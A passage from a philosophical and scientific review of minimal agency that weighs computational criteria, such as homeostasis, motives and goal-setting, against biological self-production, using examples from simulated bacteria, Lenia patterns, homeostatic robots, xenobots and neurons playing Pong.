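| Large language model | Yes | Yes | No agency, since designers set its objective |
| Bacterium | Yes | Yes | Minimal agency |
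| Human | Yes | Yes | The most agency |

The two middle columns do not distinguish the language model from the bacterium. They differ in that engineers chose the model's training objective, whereas the bacterium's organisation serves to sustain the bacterium. But as in the argument about border collies, whose breeders chose their eagerness to herd, the origin of a motive may not affect how it works now.

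Horibe and Suzuki try to make the distinction observable through two gaps. The *internal gap* is the difference between the state a system anticipates and the state it ends up in. For example, bacteria normally swim toward sugars and amino acids but turn back if the concentration becomes harmful. The *external gap* is the difference between how a system runs and an observer's best model of it. When experimenters reversed the usual link between temperature and oxygen, *E. coli* evolved to weaken its response, which a model of the original bacteria wouldn't have predicted.

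The external gap isn't a convincing measure of agency. Weather also departs from our models of it, and Horibe and Suzuki say that even a perfect model wouldn't settle whether a system is an agent, because that depends on how its organisation arose. The *E. coli* example raises a further problem, since the adaptation took many generations. By Kenton and colleagues' test, the lineage adapted rather than any individual cell, much as a thermostat adapts only through its designers. Horibe and Suzuki acknowledge that the available statistical measures are still external evaluations. Their account of a system's own frame is plausible, but an observer still has to find that frame.

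Kagan and colleagues look for something simpler inside the system, namely how it transforms information. In a Class I system, the output is the input multiplied by some factor, plus noise:

R(t) = α(t) I(t) + ε(t).

A Class II system can have memory and can change its input irreversibly, but it always does so by the same rule. An example is blindsight, in which people with damage to the visual cortex respond to things they aren't conscious of seeing. Kagan and colleagues consider a system an agent only if its own activity changes the rule, and only Class III systems meet this requirement.

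They present this as an objective alternative to frames, but their own examples suggest otherwise. They put classical on/off thermostats in Class I and "bang-bang" thermostats in Class II, although both switch fully on or fully off. The difference is whether someone models the switch alone or the whole feedback loop. The line between Class II and Class III also depends on how the system is described. A learning program uses a fixed formula to change its rule for responding to inputs. If we treat the numbers it has learned as part of its memory, the program follows one unchanging rule and belongs in Class II. Barandiaran and colleagues had the same trouble distinguishing parameters from other variables.

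### When talk of goals earns its place

Biologists can describe things in terms of goals without first deciding whether anything has goals. Bourrat and Barron distinguish whether something is a candidate for having goals from whether describing it that way is helpful, two questions that Dennett's approach treats as one. Their relocation test, which a free-living cell passes and a gene or a heart fails, identifies only the candidates.

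| | Explanation by mechanism | Explanation by goals |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate | How a bacterium switches its genes on and off | A cheetah hunts in order to eat |
| Not a candidate | The steps of a biochemical pathway | A gene "tries" to spread copies of itself |

The bottom right-hand corner is a problem for the view that useful predictions are enough to show that a system has goals. Neither genes nor hearts are good candidates for having goals, yet treating genes as though they wanted to spread has been one of the most productive ideas in evolutionary biology, and "the heart is for pumping blood" replaces a long explanation in terms of fluid dynamics and cell biology.

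Bourrat and Barron find this kind of language useful because it is brief and helps biologists form testable hypotheses by asking what a structure might be for. But it can also hide what is really happening. Biologists once thought that worker bees existed to serve their queen, which made it harder to see that the workers collectively control her. In the 1960s, critics attacked the idea that animals behave "for the good of the species" because it ignored what was happening to individual animals.

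Bourrat and Barron's test for candidates also depends on researchers' choice of which surroundings count as normal. Retrotransposons, for example, are stretches of DNA that can copy themselves to other parts of the genome. Some carry instructions for all the proteins they need and pass the test anywhere in the cell. Others pass only if a different retrotransposon has already supplied the proteins. Bourrat and Barron know of no general way to choose the normal surroundings, but once researchers have chosen them, whether the DNA gets copied doesn't depend on the observer.

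## What have built systems shown?

Bourrat and Barron's relocation test applies to biological things as they are. Engineers and biologists have also built systems that lack some feature of living things, using software, robots, oil droplets and living cells.

### Steering by metabolism

In 1969 the biologist Julius Adler found that *E. coli* swims toward some chemicals that it can't digest and ignores some that it digests readily. Receptors in its membrane detect particular molecules and control the flagella whether or not the cell is short of energy, so it can swim toward food without needing to eat. The soil bacterium *Azospirillum brasilense*, by contrast, ignores indigestible molecules that resemble its food, and if researchers block its digestion of one food, it stops approaching that food but not others. Later experiments showed that metabolism has some influence on *E. coli* too.

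Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo (2010), in *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis*, asked how well a bacterium could steer by its metabolism alone. Their simulated bacteria have no receptors and no signalling pathway. Each contains one main reaction,

M + E → C + waste,

where M is a building material, E is a source of energy, and C is a catalyst that the reaction needs in order to run. C therefore helps to make more of itself. It also decays, so a bacterium without supplies gradually loses it. The more C a bacterium contains, the more likely it is to tumble instead of swimming straight on.

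A well-fed bacterium tumbles so often that it hardly moves, while a starving one wanders off. Suppose the chance of tumbling at each step is 90 per cent in a rich area and 10 per cent in a poor one. A bacterium then moves in one step out of ten in the rich area and nine out of ten in the poor one. If we ignore the time the metabolism takes to adjust, the rich area will become nine times as crowded as the poor one.

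Egbert and colleagues spread 100 of these bacteria evenly over a square, and the bacteria gathered around the food. When the researchers added a chemical that blocked the digestion of one food, the bacteria abandoned it but still gathered around another. They also moved away from a toxin, although they had no sensor for it. One food was useless without a second chemical, and it attracted only the bacteria that had already picked up that chemical elsewhere.

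The model leaves out genes, growth, division and membrane production, but keeps a reaction that produces what it needs to continue. Nobody gave the bacteria a target, and what counts as food for them depends on their own chemistry and history. However, Egbert and colleagues chose the reaction rates by hand to produce the effects they were interested in, and they acknowledge that someone still needs to test how far the rates can vary.

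They also say that the bacteria would behave in much the same way if C didn't help to make itself. Defenders of biological agency value self-production above other features, but it doesn't produce most of the behaviour in this model. The bacteria don't need it to power their movement either, because movement uses no energy in the model. A bacterium that has lost all its C still swims in a straight line until it reaches a wall.

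A bacterium stops only where its own reaction is running well, so a spot that held it before the researchers added the blocking chemical may no longer hold it afterwards. This distinguishes the bacteria from windblown litter, since a sheltered corner collects any litter.

Egbert (2013), in *Bacterial Chemotaxis*, compared the two ways of steering within one model. Bacteria that responded only to their surroundings failed in some situations to do what would have kept them alive longer, and bacteria that responded only to their metabolism failed in others. A simple switch between the two mechanisms was enough to combine them. *E. coli* seems to have both, so its needs may affect its swimming more than Adler's results suggest, but less than they do in the simulated bacteria.

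### Patterns that repair themselves

Egbert and colleagues gave their bacteria a boundary, but a pattern in a cellular automaton has to keep itself together. Most patterns do this badly. For example, a collision usually destroys a glider.

*Discovering Sensorimotor Agency in Cellular Automata using Diversity Search* (Hamon, Etcheverry and colleagues, 2024) describes a search for tougher patterns in Lenia, a version of the Game of Life in which each square holds a number between 0 and 1. A pattern moves by growing at the front and dying away at the back. The researchers added obstacles that wipe out any part of a pattern that enters them, so a pattern can detect an obstacle only through the damage it suffers.

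The rules of this world depend on 132 numbers, and a program searched for values that produced robust, moving patterns. The program repeated four steps:

1. It picked a target position on the grid, usually a little further away than patterns had already reached.
2. It found the saved rules whose pattern had come closest to that position.
3. It adjusted the rules and the starting arrangement so that the pattern would end up closer to the target after 50 steps.
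4. It tested the new rules on 20 arrangements of obstacles and saved the result.

Later targets lay among the obstacles, so the patterns had to survive damage to reach them. The program is a kind of autotelic agent because it generates its own targets, but the patterns it produces are not autotelic.

| | Directed search | Random search |
|---|---|---|
| Simulations run | About 117,000 | 117,000 |
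| Moving patterns found | 486 | 30 |
| Moving patterns that survived more than 95 per cent of obstacle tests | 261 | 20 |

Each obstacle test lasted 2,000 steps, with 24 obstacles on the grid. The directed search found 16 times as many moving patterns as the random search. The random search's patterns were more likely to pass the test (67 per cent compared with 54), but the directed search's patterns were faster and much better at surviving moving obstacles.

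The best patterns also coped with conditions they hadn't met during the search, including walls, dead ends, random noise and changes of size. When the researchers deleted part of a pattern, the pattern regrew and set off in a new direction. Some pairs of patterns travelled together, and some collisions produced a third pattern. Fast-moving obstacles often destroyed the patterns.

Unlike most robots, these patterns have a body that they constantly rebuild and can lose, though they have no metabolism and don't need food or energy. Their motives are harder to identify, because the target positions existed only during the search and a finished pattern doesn't stop when it reaches one. The researchers wanted patterns that travelled and survived, so they selected rules that produced them.

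The search could also change the laws of nature to suit the organism, whereas a bacterium's ancestors had to evolve with the chemistry that existed. Hamon and colleagues' test for an "agent" was also undemanding. A pattern only had to stay in one piece for long enough without vanishing or spreading everywhere, and they tested for movement separately.

Patterns in Lenia can easily repair themselves because new matter can appear from nothing. *Flow-Lenia* (Plantec, Hamon and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which the total amount of matter stays the same. Several kinds of pattern can share a grid and compete for matter, which is one of the pressures living things face, although the patterns still have no chemistry.

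### Robots and networks with needs

Ashby's homeostat changed its own settings whenever one of its needles strayed too far. *Homeostatic adaptation to inversion of the visual field and other sensorimotor disruptions* (Di Paolo, 2000) describes a simulated robot with a similar ability that drove toward lights. A network of artificial neurons controlled the robot, and when a neuron's activity left a fixed range, its connections began to change. Di Paolo used simulated evolution to produce robots that could reach a series of lights while keeping their neurons within range.

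He then swapped the robots' left and right light sensors, so that light on the left seemed to come from the right. The robots could no longer reach the lights. In most cases their neurons' activity also moved outside the permitted range, which triggered changes in their connections. After a long period of failure, the robots began to reach the lights again, although they had never encountered swapped sensors during their evolution.

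This is an impressive recovery, but keeping neurons within range doesn't in itself lead a robot to a light. A robot could also keep them within range by habitually driving in circles. Neural stability and light-seeking presumably go together in these robots because Di Paolo's evolutionary process favoured those that achieved both.

A related simulation from 2010 relied more heavily on selection. In *Accommodating Homeostatically Stable Dynamical Regimes to Cope with Different Environmental Conditions*, Santos, Husbands and Froese swapped an agent's sensors every 250 seconds throughout its life. They scored the agent higher for failing with swapped sensors during the first half of its life and for succeeding with them during the second half, so they had selected for its recovery. Instability helped the agent learn, but they found that once it had adapted, it could switch between normal and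 swapped vision without its neurons leaving the permitted range.

In both simulations, researchers chose the lights as the target and decided what range of neural activity was acceptable. The robots didn't get energy from the lights, and neurons weren't damaged when their activity left the range. In *Robotics Inspired in the Organism*, Di Paolo (2010) returned to these models and considered whether a habit could have an autonomous identity, separate from the organism's. If it could, the robot might be preserving a way of behaving rather than a body.

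Other researchers have given robots needs more like an animal's. The robot in *Cognition-inspired homeostasis can balance conflicting needs in robots* (2018) fails if it gets too hot or its charge runs too low. It kept itself charged while doing another task.

Simulated agents have learned to move their bodies through homeostatic reward, which they receive for bringing their internal state closer to balance. Yoshida and colleagues describe whole-body movement as a side effect, since an agent has to reach food before it can eat. The reward has to depend on need if it is to produce homeostatic behaviour. Laurencon and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment in which a simple reward for capturing food failed to do so. This isn't surprising, because an agent that earns the same reward for every meal has no reason to stop when it is full.

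A machine can also protect an essential variable without sensing it. Ségas, Opra and colleagues (2026), in *From Temperature-Limited to Battery-Limited Legged Locomotion*, worked with a four-legged robot whose joint motors overheat long before its battery runs out. The motors warm up too slowly for a learning program to connect a step with the heat it causes. The researchers therefore built a model that predicts the temperature each motor will eventually reach if the robot keeps walking the same way. During training, they rewarded the robot for lowering the highest of these predictions.

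The robot learned to produce less heat and to spread it more evenly. Its policy has no temperature input, so if everything else is the same, it will send identical commands to cool motors and to motors that are about to shut down. The researchers' model did all the forecasting during training, although an observer might think the robot was looking after itself.

Like the simulated walker of 2021, these machines have programs that work equally well whatever state their bodies are in. In *Need is All You Need* (2022), Kingson Man, Antonio Damasio and Hartmut Neven built a neural network whose own state affects how well it learns. The network classifies images of handwritten digits, and its classifications raise or lower its learning rate, so a mistake can make it worse at learning from later mistakes.

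The vulnerable network adapted better than an ordinary one when the researchers kept changing which label went with which image, and its advantage was greatest when the labels changed fastest. Ordinary networks may do worse because they keep the same learning rate when they need to unlearn things quickly. If so, an engineer could get the same benefit by adjusting the learning rate directly, without giving the network any needs.

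The researchers also decided what effect each digit would have. The network's actions affect its performance but don't threaten its existence. If its learning rate falls to zero, it stops learning but doesn't decay, and someone can restore it by changing one number.

### Movement without needs

Some simple systems move in lifelike ways without any program. In 2007 Martin Hanczyc and colleagues described oil droplets that swim through alkaline water. A chemical in the oil reacts with the water to produce a kind of soap, which lowers the surface tension. If there is slightly more soap on one side, the difference in surface tension pulls the surface along and sets the droplet moving. As it moves, the droplet leaves its waste behind and enters fresh water, where the reaction can continue. When the water is more alkaline in one direction, the droplet goes that way.

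This resembles metabolism-based chemotaxis, since a reaction drives the movement and the movement helps keep the reaction going. But the droplet doesn't make its own fuel or oil, and it stops when its initial fuel runs out. It can't slow down to save fuel, and it has no use for anything at its destination.

In 2010 István Lagzi, Bartosz Grzybowski and colleagues got droplets to find their way through a maze. They filled the maze with an alkaline solution and placed a source of acid at the exit. The acid spread back through the passages, forming a gradient that the droplets followed to the exit. The route was found mostly by the spreading acid, since the droplets needed only to follow the gradient. The experimenters chose the destination by deciding where to put the acid.

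In *Run and tumble dynamics of a soft robotic cell*, Mohapatra, Wéry and colleagues (2026) put a small robot inside a loose paper ring on a flat surface, making a "cell" that moves like a bacterium on a much larger scale. The robot alternates between driving forward and turning, with each phase lasting a random time between 0.4 and 1.2 seconds. As it pushes against the paper, the whole cell moves, stops and sets off again in a new direction.

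A paper ring with a radius of 4 centimetres moves whenever the robot inside drives forward and stops whenever the robot turns. In a ring with a radius of 12 centimetres, the robot spends much of its time crossing the space inside, so the ring's stops no longer match the robot's program. The lengths of these stops follow an exponential distribution, which means that the ring's chance of setting off in the next moment doesn't depend on how long it has been still. The researchers hadn't programmed this pattern. The ring travels in fairly straight lines over short times but wanders at random over long times, as a bacterium does in water without a food gradient.

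The robot has a ring in place of a cell's membrane, and a motor and a random program in place of its chemistry. It moves like a bacterium but doesn't make the adjustments that take a bacterium toward food. It has no goal, and nothing it encounters makes its situation better or worse. Run-and-tumble movement is therefore evidence of agency only if something about the system's situation changes when it tumbles.

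*Active Matter as a framework for living systems-inspired Robophysics* (Janzen, Maselli and colleagues, 2025) reviews self-propelled particles and small robots that flock, swarm or transport loads together. It notes that most models of these systems have no internal decision-making or goal-directed dynamics. Flocking, for example, can result entirely from simple interactions between neighbours.

### Frog and human cells in new shapes

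Biologists can also build systems from living cells taken out of an organism. In 2020 Sam Kriegman, Douglas Blackiston, Michael Levin and Josh Bongard made the first *xenobots*, clusters less than a millimetre across made of cells from embryos of the frog *Xenopus laevis*. A program tested many body shapes in simulation and kept those that moved best. Blackiston then built some of the designs by hand from skin cells and heart muscle cells, shaping them with tiny surgical tools. The heart cells contracted and pushed the xenobots along.

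In 2021 the team made another kind of xenobot without sculpting it. They removed tissue that would normally have become a tadpole's skin and let it develop in a dish. It formed a ball that swam using the cilia covering its surface, small hairs that tadpoles use to move mucus over their skin. When the researchers cut a xenobot nearly in half, it closed the wound and recovered its shape.

When the researchers scattered loose frog cells in the dish, swimming xenobots pushed some of them into piles, and the larger piles developed into new xenobots. The process soon stopped, but it lasted for more generations when the researchers used a C-shaped design found by computer search. The researchers called this a new form of reproduction. A sceptic can reply that the researchers supplied the cells, and that xenobots also sweep up inert particles. The piles develop because embryonic frog cells stick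 together and grow cilia, even without a xenobot.

*Anthrobots*, which Gizem Gumuskaya, Levin and colleagues described in 2023, each grow from a single cell taken from the lining of an adult human's airway. These cells normally form hollow balls with the cilia on the inside, but the researchers changed the growing conditions so that the cilia ended up on the outside. Some anthrobots swim in straight lines, some swim in circles, and others wiggle in place. When the researchers put clusters of them on a damaged layer of human neurons, the neurons grew back across the gap beneath the clusters.

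The repair of the neurons is surprising, but it doesn't show that the anthrobots were trying to repair anything, because the researchers made the scratch and put the anthrobots there. The different ways of swimming have a mechanical explanation. Anthrobots with cilia all over tend to wiggle, while those with uneven coverage travel further.

Xenobots and anthrobots have lost the source organism's usual body plan and have no nervous system. They keep its genes and metabolism, and their cells still make and repair their own membranes. Their shapes are new, so natural selection can't have favoured those shapes for what they do. Yet they hold together, heal and move around, which is evidence against the idea that a body needs a long evolutionary history to do so.

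It is harder to say whether the whole construct has goals. Each cell regulates itself, and healing shows that the cells can restore a shape together. But a swimming xenobot doesn't need to find food, because its cells contain yolk, and its path may depend only on where its cilia are. Kenton and colleagues' test suggests a better experiment, in which researchers would reverse the effect of a xenobot's movements on something it needs. If the xenobot is an agent, it should eventually change how it moves. The original experiments showed that the constructs could move and repair themselves, but did not show that they moved in order to achieve an outcome.

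Levin and Resnik, who count even a thermostat as an agent, require less than this. They consider restoring a shape after an injury a clear case of pursuing a goal.

### Neurons and Pong

In 2022 Brett Kagan and colleagues grew about 800,000 human or mouse neurons on a chip covered with electrodes and connected them to a simplified version of the video game Pong. Electrical pulses in one part of the culture represented the ball's position. A computer measured activity in other parts and used it to move the paddle up or down.

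When the paddle hit the ball, the neurons received a brief, regular burst of pulses, and when it missed, they received pulses at random times and places. They received no reward such as dopamine. The free energy principle suggests that the neurons should act to make their input more predictable, which here meant hitting the ball. Within five minutes the cultures were playing longer rallies. Cultures that got no feedback, or only silence after a miss, didn't improve in this way.

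The neurons keep their metabolism, but the game replaces the animal's body, its senses and everything it could do for itself. The researchers chose to follow each miss with noise, so the goal of hitting the ball was theirs. If neurons do act to avoid unpredictable input, that more basic motive could be the neurons' own, since no one programmed it into them.

But there is a simpler explanation, which works like the homeostat. Random pulses may disrupt the preceding pattern of activity. Patterns that lead to misses would then keep changing while those that lead to hits would last, even if the neurons had no preference for predictability. The comparison with silence doesn't exclude this explanation, because silence doesn't disrupt anything. The pulses after a miss were also stronger and lasted longer than those after a hit. To test whether predictability matters, researchers would need to compare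 signals of equal strength and length that differed only in regularity.

Most of the public argument was about the word "sentience". The paper's title said that the neurons "exhibit sentience", which Kagan and colleagues defined as responding to sensory impressions through adaptive internal processes. In 2023 Fuat Balcı and many other neuroscientists objected in the same journal that the experiment didn't justify this claim or the claim of intelligence. Kagan and colleagues replied that they had defined their terms, and later joined other researchers in calling for a shared vocabulary.

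The critics had a good point, because most people use "sentience" to mean the capacity to feel. By the paper's definition, Di Paolo's robot would be sentient too, since it responds to light and its connections adapt when things go wrong. The definition makes the claim easier to defend but much less interesting. It also has little bearing on agency, which depends on what the neurons do and why, not on whether they feel anything.

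Later experiments have concentrated on learning. Moein Khajehnejad and colleagues compared the cultures with reinforcement learning programs that had equally little practice at the game, and found that the cultures improved faster. This is evidence of how efficiently neurons learn, but not of whose goal they are pursuing. Ash Robbins and colleagues used small pieces of mouse brain tissue, grown from stem cells, to balance a simulated pole. A program trained the tissue with electrical pulses, which it chose according to how well earlier pulses had worked. Tissue trained this way did better than tissue that received random pulses or none. This is a good comparison, but the program was learning as well, so the improvement is partly due to the program.

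### Changing one thing at a time

Xenobots and cultured neurons have a new form and a new history, but they keep the metabolism of ordinary cells. The simulations lack metabolism, although it is disputed whether a simulated reaction like the one in Egbert and colleagues' bacteria counts as one, and a designer still chooses their rules, targets or acceptable ranges. If a xenobot turned out to have goals and a Lenia pattern didn't, we couldn't tell whether metabolism made the difference, because the two also differ in their material, their evolutionary past and how people made them.

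A few experiments change only one thing. Adler offered *E. coli* molecules it could detect but not digest, which separated the signal from its value as food. Egbert compared two ways of steering in the same simulated cell. Hamon and colleagues repeated their search without obstacles and found the resulting patterns less robust, so the robustness came from exposure to obstacles and not simply from having to travel further. But most comparisons of this kind vary the training or the reward, not the biology.

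A direct test of whether self-maintenance matters would compare two systems with the same sensors, body and task. One would have to rebuild its controller from what it collected, while the other's controller would never wear out. If both adapted equally well to new situations, self-maintenance wouldn't be necessary for that kind of behaviour. Man, Damasio and Neven's network comes closest, because its choices affect its own ability to learn, but it doesn't build or repair anything.

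The table compares the main systems against the three computational criteria. Several systems keep an internal variable within limits, though usually nobody has shown that they do so optimally. The evidence that they have motives of their own is weaker, and none has been shown to set a goal.

| System | Keeps internal variables viable | Has motives that no outside task supplies | Sets goals |
|---|---|---|---|
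| Simulated metabolism-based bacterium | Partly; it tends to stay where its reaction runs well | Arguably; its needs come from its chemistry, which researchers tuned | No |
| Lenia pattern | It maintains its shape but has no energy store to regulate | No; researchers selected for travel and survival | No; the search program set the targets |
| Di Paolo's simulated robot | Yes, for the activity of its neurons | No; researchers chose the lights and the permitted range | No |
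| Agents with homeostatic reward | Yes, through training | No outside task, but programmers chose the set points | No |
| Four-legged robot with cooler motors | Yes, but without sensing temperature | No; the designers chose the aim | No |
| Network with a vulnerable learning rate | Yes, for its own learning rate | No; researchers chose what each digit does | No |
| Self-propelled droplet | No; it runs until its fuel is gone | No task, but no evidence of a motive either | No |
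| Soft robotic cell | No | No; it follows a random program | No |
| Xenobots and anthrobots | Yes in each cell; as a whole, they can hold together and xenobots can heal | Unclear; their movement may depend only on their shape and cilia | Not shown |
| Neurons playing Pong | Yes in each cell, with nutrients from the researchers | Disputed; they may avoid unpredictable input | No; researchers chose the game |

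## What might be lost when the biology is left out?

Many built systems regulate something, but people decided what they should regulate and within what limits. Some biologists and philosophers think the computational criteria for agency therefore leave out something essential. Their argument has three premises:

1. An organism has to make and repair itself, and its norms come from this need. Food is good for a bacterium because a bacterium without food falls apart.
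2. A designed system gets its set points from its designers, and it loses nothing by missing them.
3. Both kinds of system can meet the computational criteria, because the criteria don't mention self-production.

If all three are true, the criteria capture the form of agency without its source.

The second premise is too strong, since a robot that overheats may burn out its motors. Defenders would reply that a burnt-out motor is a loss only to whoever wanted it to run. That reply works only if they can explain why damage to a cell is different.

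### Parts that make each other

Álvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio base their explanation on *closure of constraints*. A constraint steers a process without being used up by it. Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, give the example of an enzyme, which changes the speed of a reaction but is unaltered by it. A system has closure when its constraints depend on one another for their production. In a cell, the membrane keeps the enzymes together, and the enzymes make the membrane's molecules. A candle flame lacks closure because it doesn't make its own wick, even though it melts the wax that feeds it.

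In *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, Fulda describes closure as the first half of Moreno and Mossio's account. The second half is agency, which they define as interacting with the environment in a way that maintains this organisation. By this definition too, a bacterium swimming toward food is an agent.

The most persuasive part of this account is the step from dependence to norms. A leaking membrane is bad whatever biologists think, because the leak threatens the processes that produce the membrane, whereas a thermostat that lets a room get cold is bad only because somebody wanted the room warm.

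Closure also makes some failures permanent, whereas a robot with a flat battery can be recharged. Suppose a cell has 1,000 molecules of a catalyst that it needs to make more of that catalyst, and half of them break down every hour. If the cell goes without food for five hours, about 31 molecules remain, and it can recover. After fifteen hours there are almost certainly none, and food no longer helps because no catalyst is left to use it.

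Fulda objects that Moreno and Mossio find a place for agency in the physical world but leave agency with nothing to explain. If closure and chemistry account for everything a bacterium does, we don't need to mention its goals. Fulda proposes starting with behaviour instead. If a gazelle had jumped left, the cheetah chasing it would have turned left. An amoeba chases its prey in a similar way, though by a completely different mechanism. Biologists can identify agents by such patterns, then use closure to explain what makes the patterns physically possible.

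This remedy weakens the case against separating agency from biology. If closure is only what makes agency possible in organisms, something else might make it possible in machines. Fulda still excludes guided missiles, but on the separate ground that their designers determined their goals.

### The argument that agency is not computational

Jaeger and colleagues go further than Moreno and Mossio. They argue that no algorithm could be an agent, however sophisticated it was.

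Jaeger and colleagues begin with the problem of deciding what is relevant. An algorithm works in a "small world", where the symbols and the rules for handling them are fixed in advance. Organisms live in a "large world", where an indefinite number of things might matter. A paramecium, for example, is so small that it has to drill through water as if through syrup, while a porpoise has to deal with the water's flow. What matters about the water depends on the organism's body and goals. They argue that an algorithm has no goals of its own, so nothing can be relevant to it.

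Some theorists trace an organism's goals to its self-production and its motivation to its fragility. In their view, a system that can't perish or even be damaged has no reason to act.

Jaeger and colleagues then rely on a conjecture by the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen. In a living system, the things that carry out processes also produce one another. Rosen argued that an algorithm can imitate parts of such a system but never capture all of it. Jaeger and colleagues compare this limit to Kurt Gödel's proof that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unprovable.

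Finally, they argue that nobody can list an organism's possibilities in advance, because its goals, its actions and the opportunities around it keep changing one another. When the ancestors of bats began to fly, they could chase flying insects. A list of the options open to earlier, flightless animals wouldn't have included that.

This last step is the strongest because it identifies a real limitation of the computational models, even the Self-Preserving Agent. A Markov decision process starts with a fixed set of states and actions, and a homeostatic model starts with a fixed set of essential variables.

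However, a program can produce things that nobody listed. The rule for Conway's Game of Life has no term for gliders, and people found them by running it. Cells also follow physical laws that have no terms for food or danger, and Jaeger and colleagues say their account is compatible with known physics. If a computer could simulate the physics accurately enough, new possibilities would appear in the simulation too. To rule this out, Jaeger and colleagues need Rosen's conjecture to show that some physical processes aren't computable.

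Circular dependence alone doesn't establish Rosen's conclusion. In the equations x = 1 + y/2 and y = 1 + x/2, each number depends on the other, but a computer can approximate the solution by guessing that both are 0 and repeatedly putting the results back into the equations. This gives 1, then 1.5, then 1.75 for both numbers, approaching the correct answer of 2. The example doesn't refute Rosen, because he was concerned with processes that build each other.

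Even if Rosen was right, a simulation might leave out only details that don't matter to agency. Jaeger and colleagues also point out that somebody has to start an algorithm running, but no cell starts itself either, since every cell alive today came from an earlier one.

### Metabolism against the free energy principle

In *A Drive to Survive*, the philosopher Kathryn Nave (2025) argues against one computational theory, the free energy principle, which claims that a living system survives by keeping to its most likely pattern of activity. According to New Books Network's page on the book, she objects that organisms are inherently unstable and continually produce themselves through metabolism.

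In a passage that the host of the podcast Brain Inspired read out in an interview with her, Nave writes that the structures that channel an organism's energy also depend on that flow. The cells of a blood vessel, for example, soon die if the blood stops, whereas a riverbed is still there after a dry summer.

*A Matter of Time* (López-Díaz and Gershenson, 2026) cites Nave's point that the principle's mathematics fits a pendulum as well as a fish and can't identify which systems produce their own boundaries. This is probably the best point against the principle.

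An organism's pattern also changes. A tadpole that kept to its usual states would never leave the water. A defender of the free energy principle could say that the relevant pattern covers the whole life cycle. That works for tadpoles because biologists have seen many of them grow up, but it is less helpful for changes that have never happened before. Chollat-Namy and Montévil (2025), in *What Drives the Brain?*, argue that living systems can reorganise themselves in ways nobody could have specified beforehand, and that some disorganisation makes this possible.

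Nave's argument does not show that a computational theory has to leave out self-production. Egbert and colleagues' simulated bacteria already have a simple form of self-production, and a computational theory could require it.

### Four conditions and how to test them

López-Díaz and Gershenson have tried to turn self-production into something that biologists can measure. They separate four conditions that other writers often run together.

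| Condition | What it requires | What falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | The system makes and maintains the constraints it needs to continue, using matter and energy from outside | A flame |
| Goal-directedness | It tends toward states that keep it viable | A thermostat, whose goal comes from outside |
| Agency | Processes that it maintains itself adjust its dealings with its surroundings in anticipation of what may happen | A fixed controller with variables that someone else chose |
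| Open-endedness | It can change what it senses, what it can do and what counts as viable | A program that adjusts its settings within a fixed set of options |

In organisms, each condition builds on the one before. A cell, for example, has to maintain itself before it can steer toward what keeps it going. But López-Díaz and Gershenson stress that this is only a *partial order*, in which some systems rank neither above nor below each other. One organisation ranks below another only if the second has every relation the first has. Suppose one chemical system retains traces of its past but can't maintain itself, while another maintains itself but has no sensors. Each has something the other lacks, so neither ranks higher. Likewise, a virus outside its host and a guided missile can't be ranked on a single scale.

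López-Díaz and Gershenson's account of agency depends on time. An enzyme may act in a fraction of a second, last for hours and take minutes to replace. A cell therefore depends on replacements it began making earlier, and they see this as the root of anticipation. But a cell could make an enzyme at a constant rate and always have enough without forecasting anything. They accept that depending on the past isn't sufficient for agency, and also require that the system can revise how its sensing guides its actions.

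To test for closure, a researcher first chooses what to explain and where to draw the system's boundary. The researcher then separates slow-changing constraints from the faster processes they steer, and graphs which parts produce or maintain which others. Next, the researcher disturbs individual constraints to see whether they matter and whether the system can restore them. For example, a cell can make more enzymes if some are destroyed, but a robot that loses its controller needs a technician to replace it. Finally, the researcher repeats the analysis with other plausible boundaries and timescales.

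López-Díaz and Gershenson also propose six measures, three of which bear directly on agency. The first, the Semantic Closure Index, concerns "interpreters", the parts that turn signals into effects:

SCI = Σ W(i) m(i) f(i) / Σ W(i).

W(i) is how much interpreter i matters to the system's viability. m(i) is 1 if the system makes or maintains that part itself, and f(i) is 1 if disturbing the part disrupts the link between sensing and action. Otherwise each is 0. Suppose a system has a receptor with a weight of 5, a signalling protein with a weight of 3 and a motor with a weight of 2, and disturbing any of them disrupts that link. If the system makes or maintains everything except the motor, its score is 8/10, or 0.8. A robot with three equivalent parts scores 0 if they were made in a factory and it doesn't maintain them itself.

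The second measure, Measurement–Control Complementarity, averages the mutual information between present sensing and later action and that between present action and later sensing, after allowing for the system's internal state and viability.

The third, the Anticipatory Modulation Index, measures how much better a researcher can predict a system's actions by including internal variables that represent possible futures. López-Díaz and Gershenson add an experimental version, in which the researcher checks whether these variables help predict the system's future viability, then disrupts them to see whether the system becomes worse at protecting it. Both results are necessary, because a variable might predict viability without affecting it, or affect it only through ordinary feedback.

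Of the other three measures, one counts new and useful links between sensing and action, one tests whether novelty keeps appearing, and one compares the skills a system gains while staying viable with the resources it uses to learn them.

López-Díaz and Gershenson suggest what some of these measures would show, but they haven't yet made the comparison. They expect polymer bubbles that grow and reproduce under light to score low on semantic closure and anticipation, which would mean that the bubbles reproduce without being agents. For the slime mould *Physarum*, a single cell without neurons, they suggest disrupting its internal calcium rhythms while leaving the surrounding food gradients in place. If the mould then behaved less adaptively, that would be evidence that its internal state had been guiding its behaviour.

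A well-designed robot could score highly on the second and third measures, as López-Díaz and Gershenson say of the second, so the index separates robots from bacteria mainly by semantic closure. It could show that a capable robot doesn't make its own parts, but not whether this stops the robot from being an agent. López-Díaz and Gershenson already answer that question in their definition, before measuring anything.

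### Is survival just another goal?

One reply to the biological argument is that survival is just one example of a difficult, long-range goal in a changing environment, as Ma and Narayanan (2026) describe it in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*. If organisms became intelligent because survival is hard, a sufficiently complex goal in a digital world might have the same effect.

Ma and Narayanan's argument is a good reply to anyone who thinks that only a mortal body can produce skilful behaviour. But their subject is intelligence, and they regard creating goals autonomously as a human trait that intelligence doesn't require. In their main example, a person asks a language-model agent to make a certain amount of money online. They assume that the agent's computing power and energy are practically free, so it doesn't have to earn its own upkeep. The example shows how an agent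 without a body might pursue a goal, but a person provides that goal.

A second reply is that self-production matters but does not have to be biological. López-Díaz and Gershenson say that a nonliving system could be an agent if it regenerated its own constraints, had norms based on its own viability and could anticipate. Moreno, in *On Minimal Autonomous Agency*, distinguishes the simplest agent we know of from the simplest one that could exist, but still thinks that people building artificial agents need to learn from how biology produced agents. On this view, biology is a guide to the organisation an agent needs, and its particular materials may not matter.

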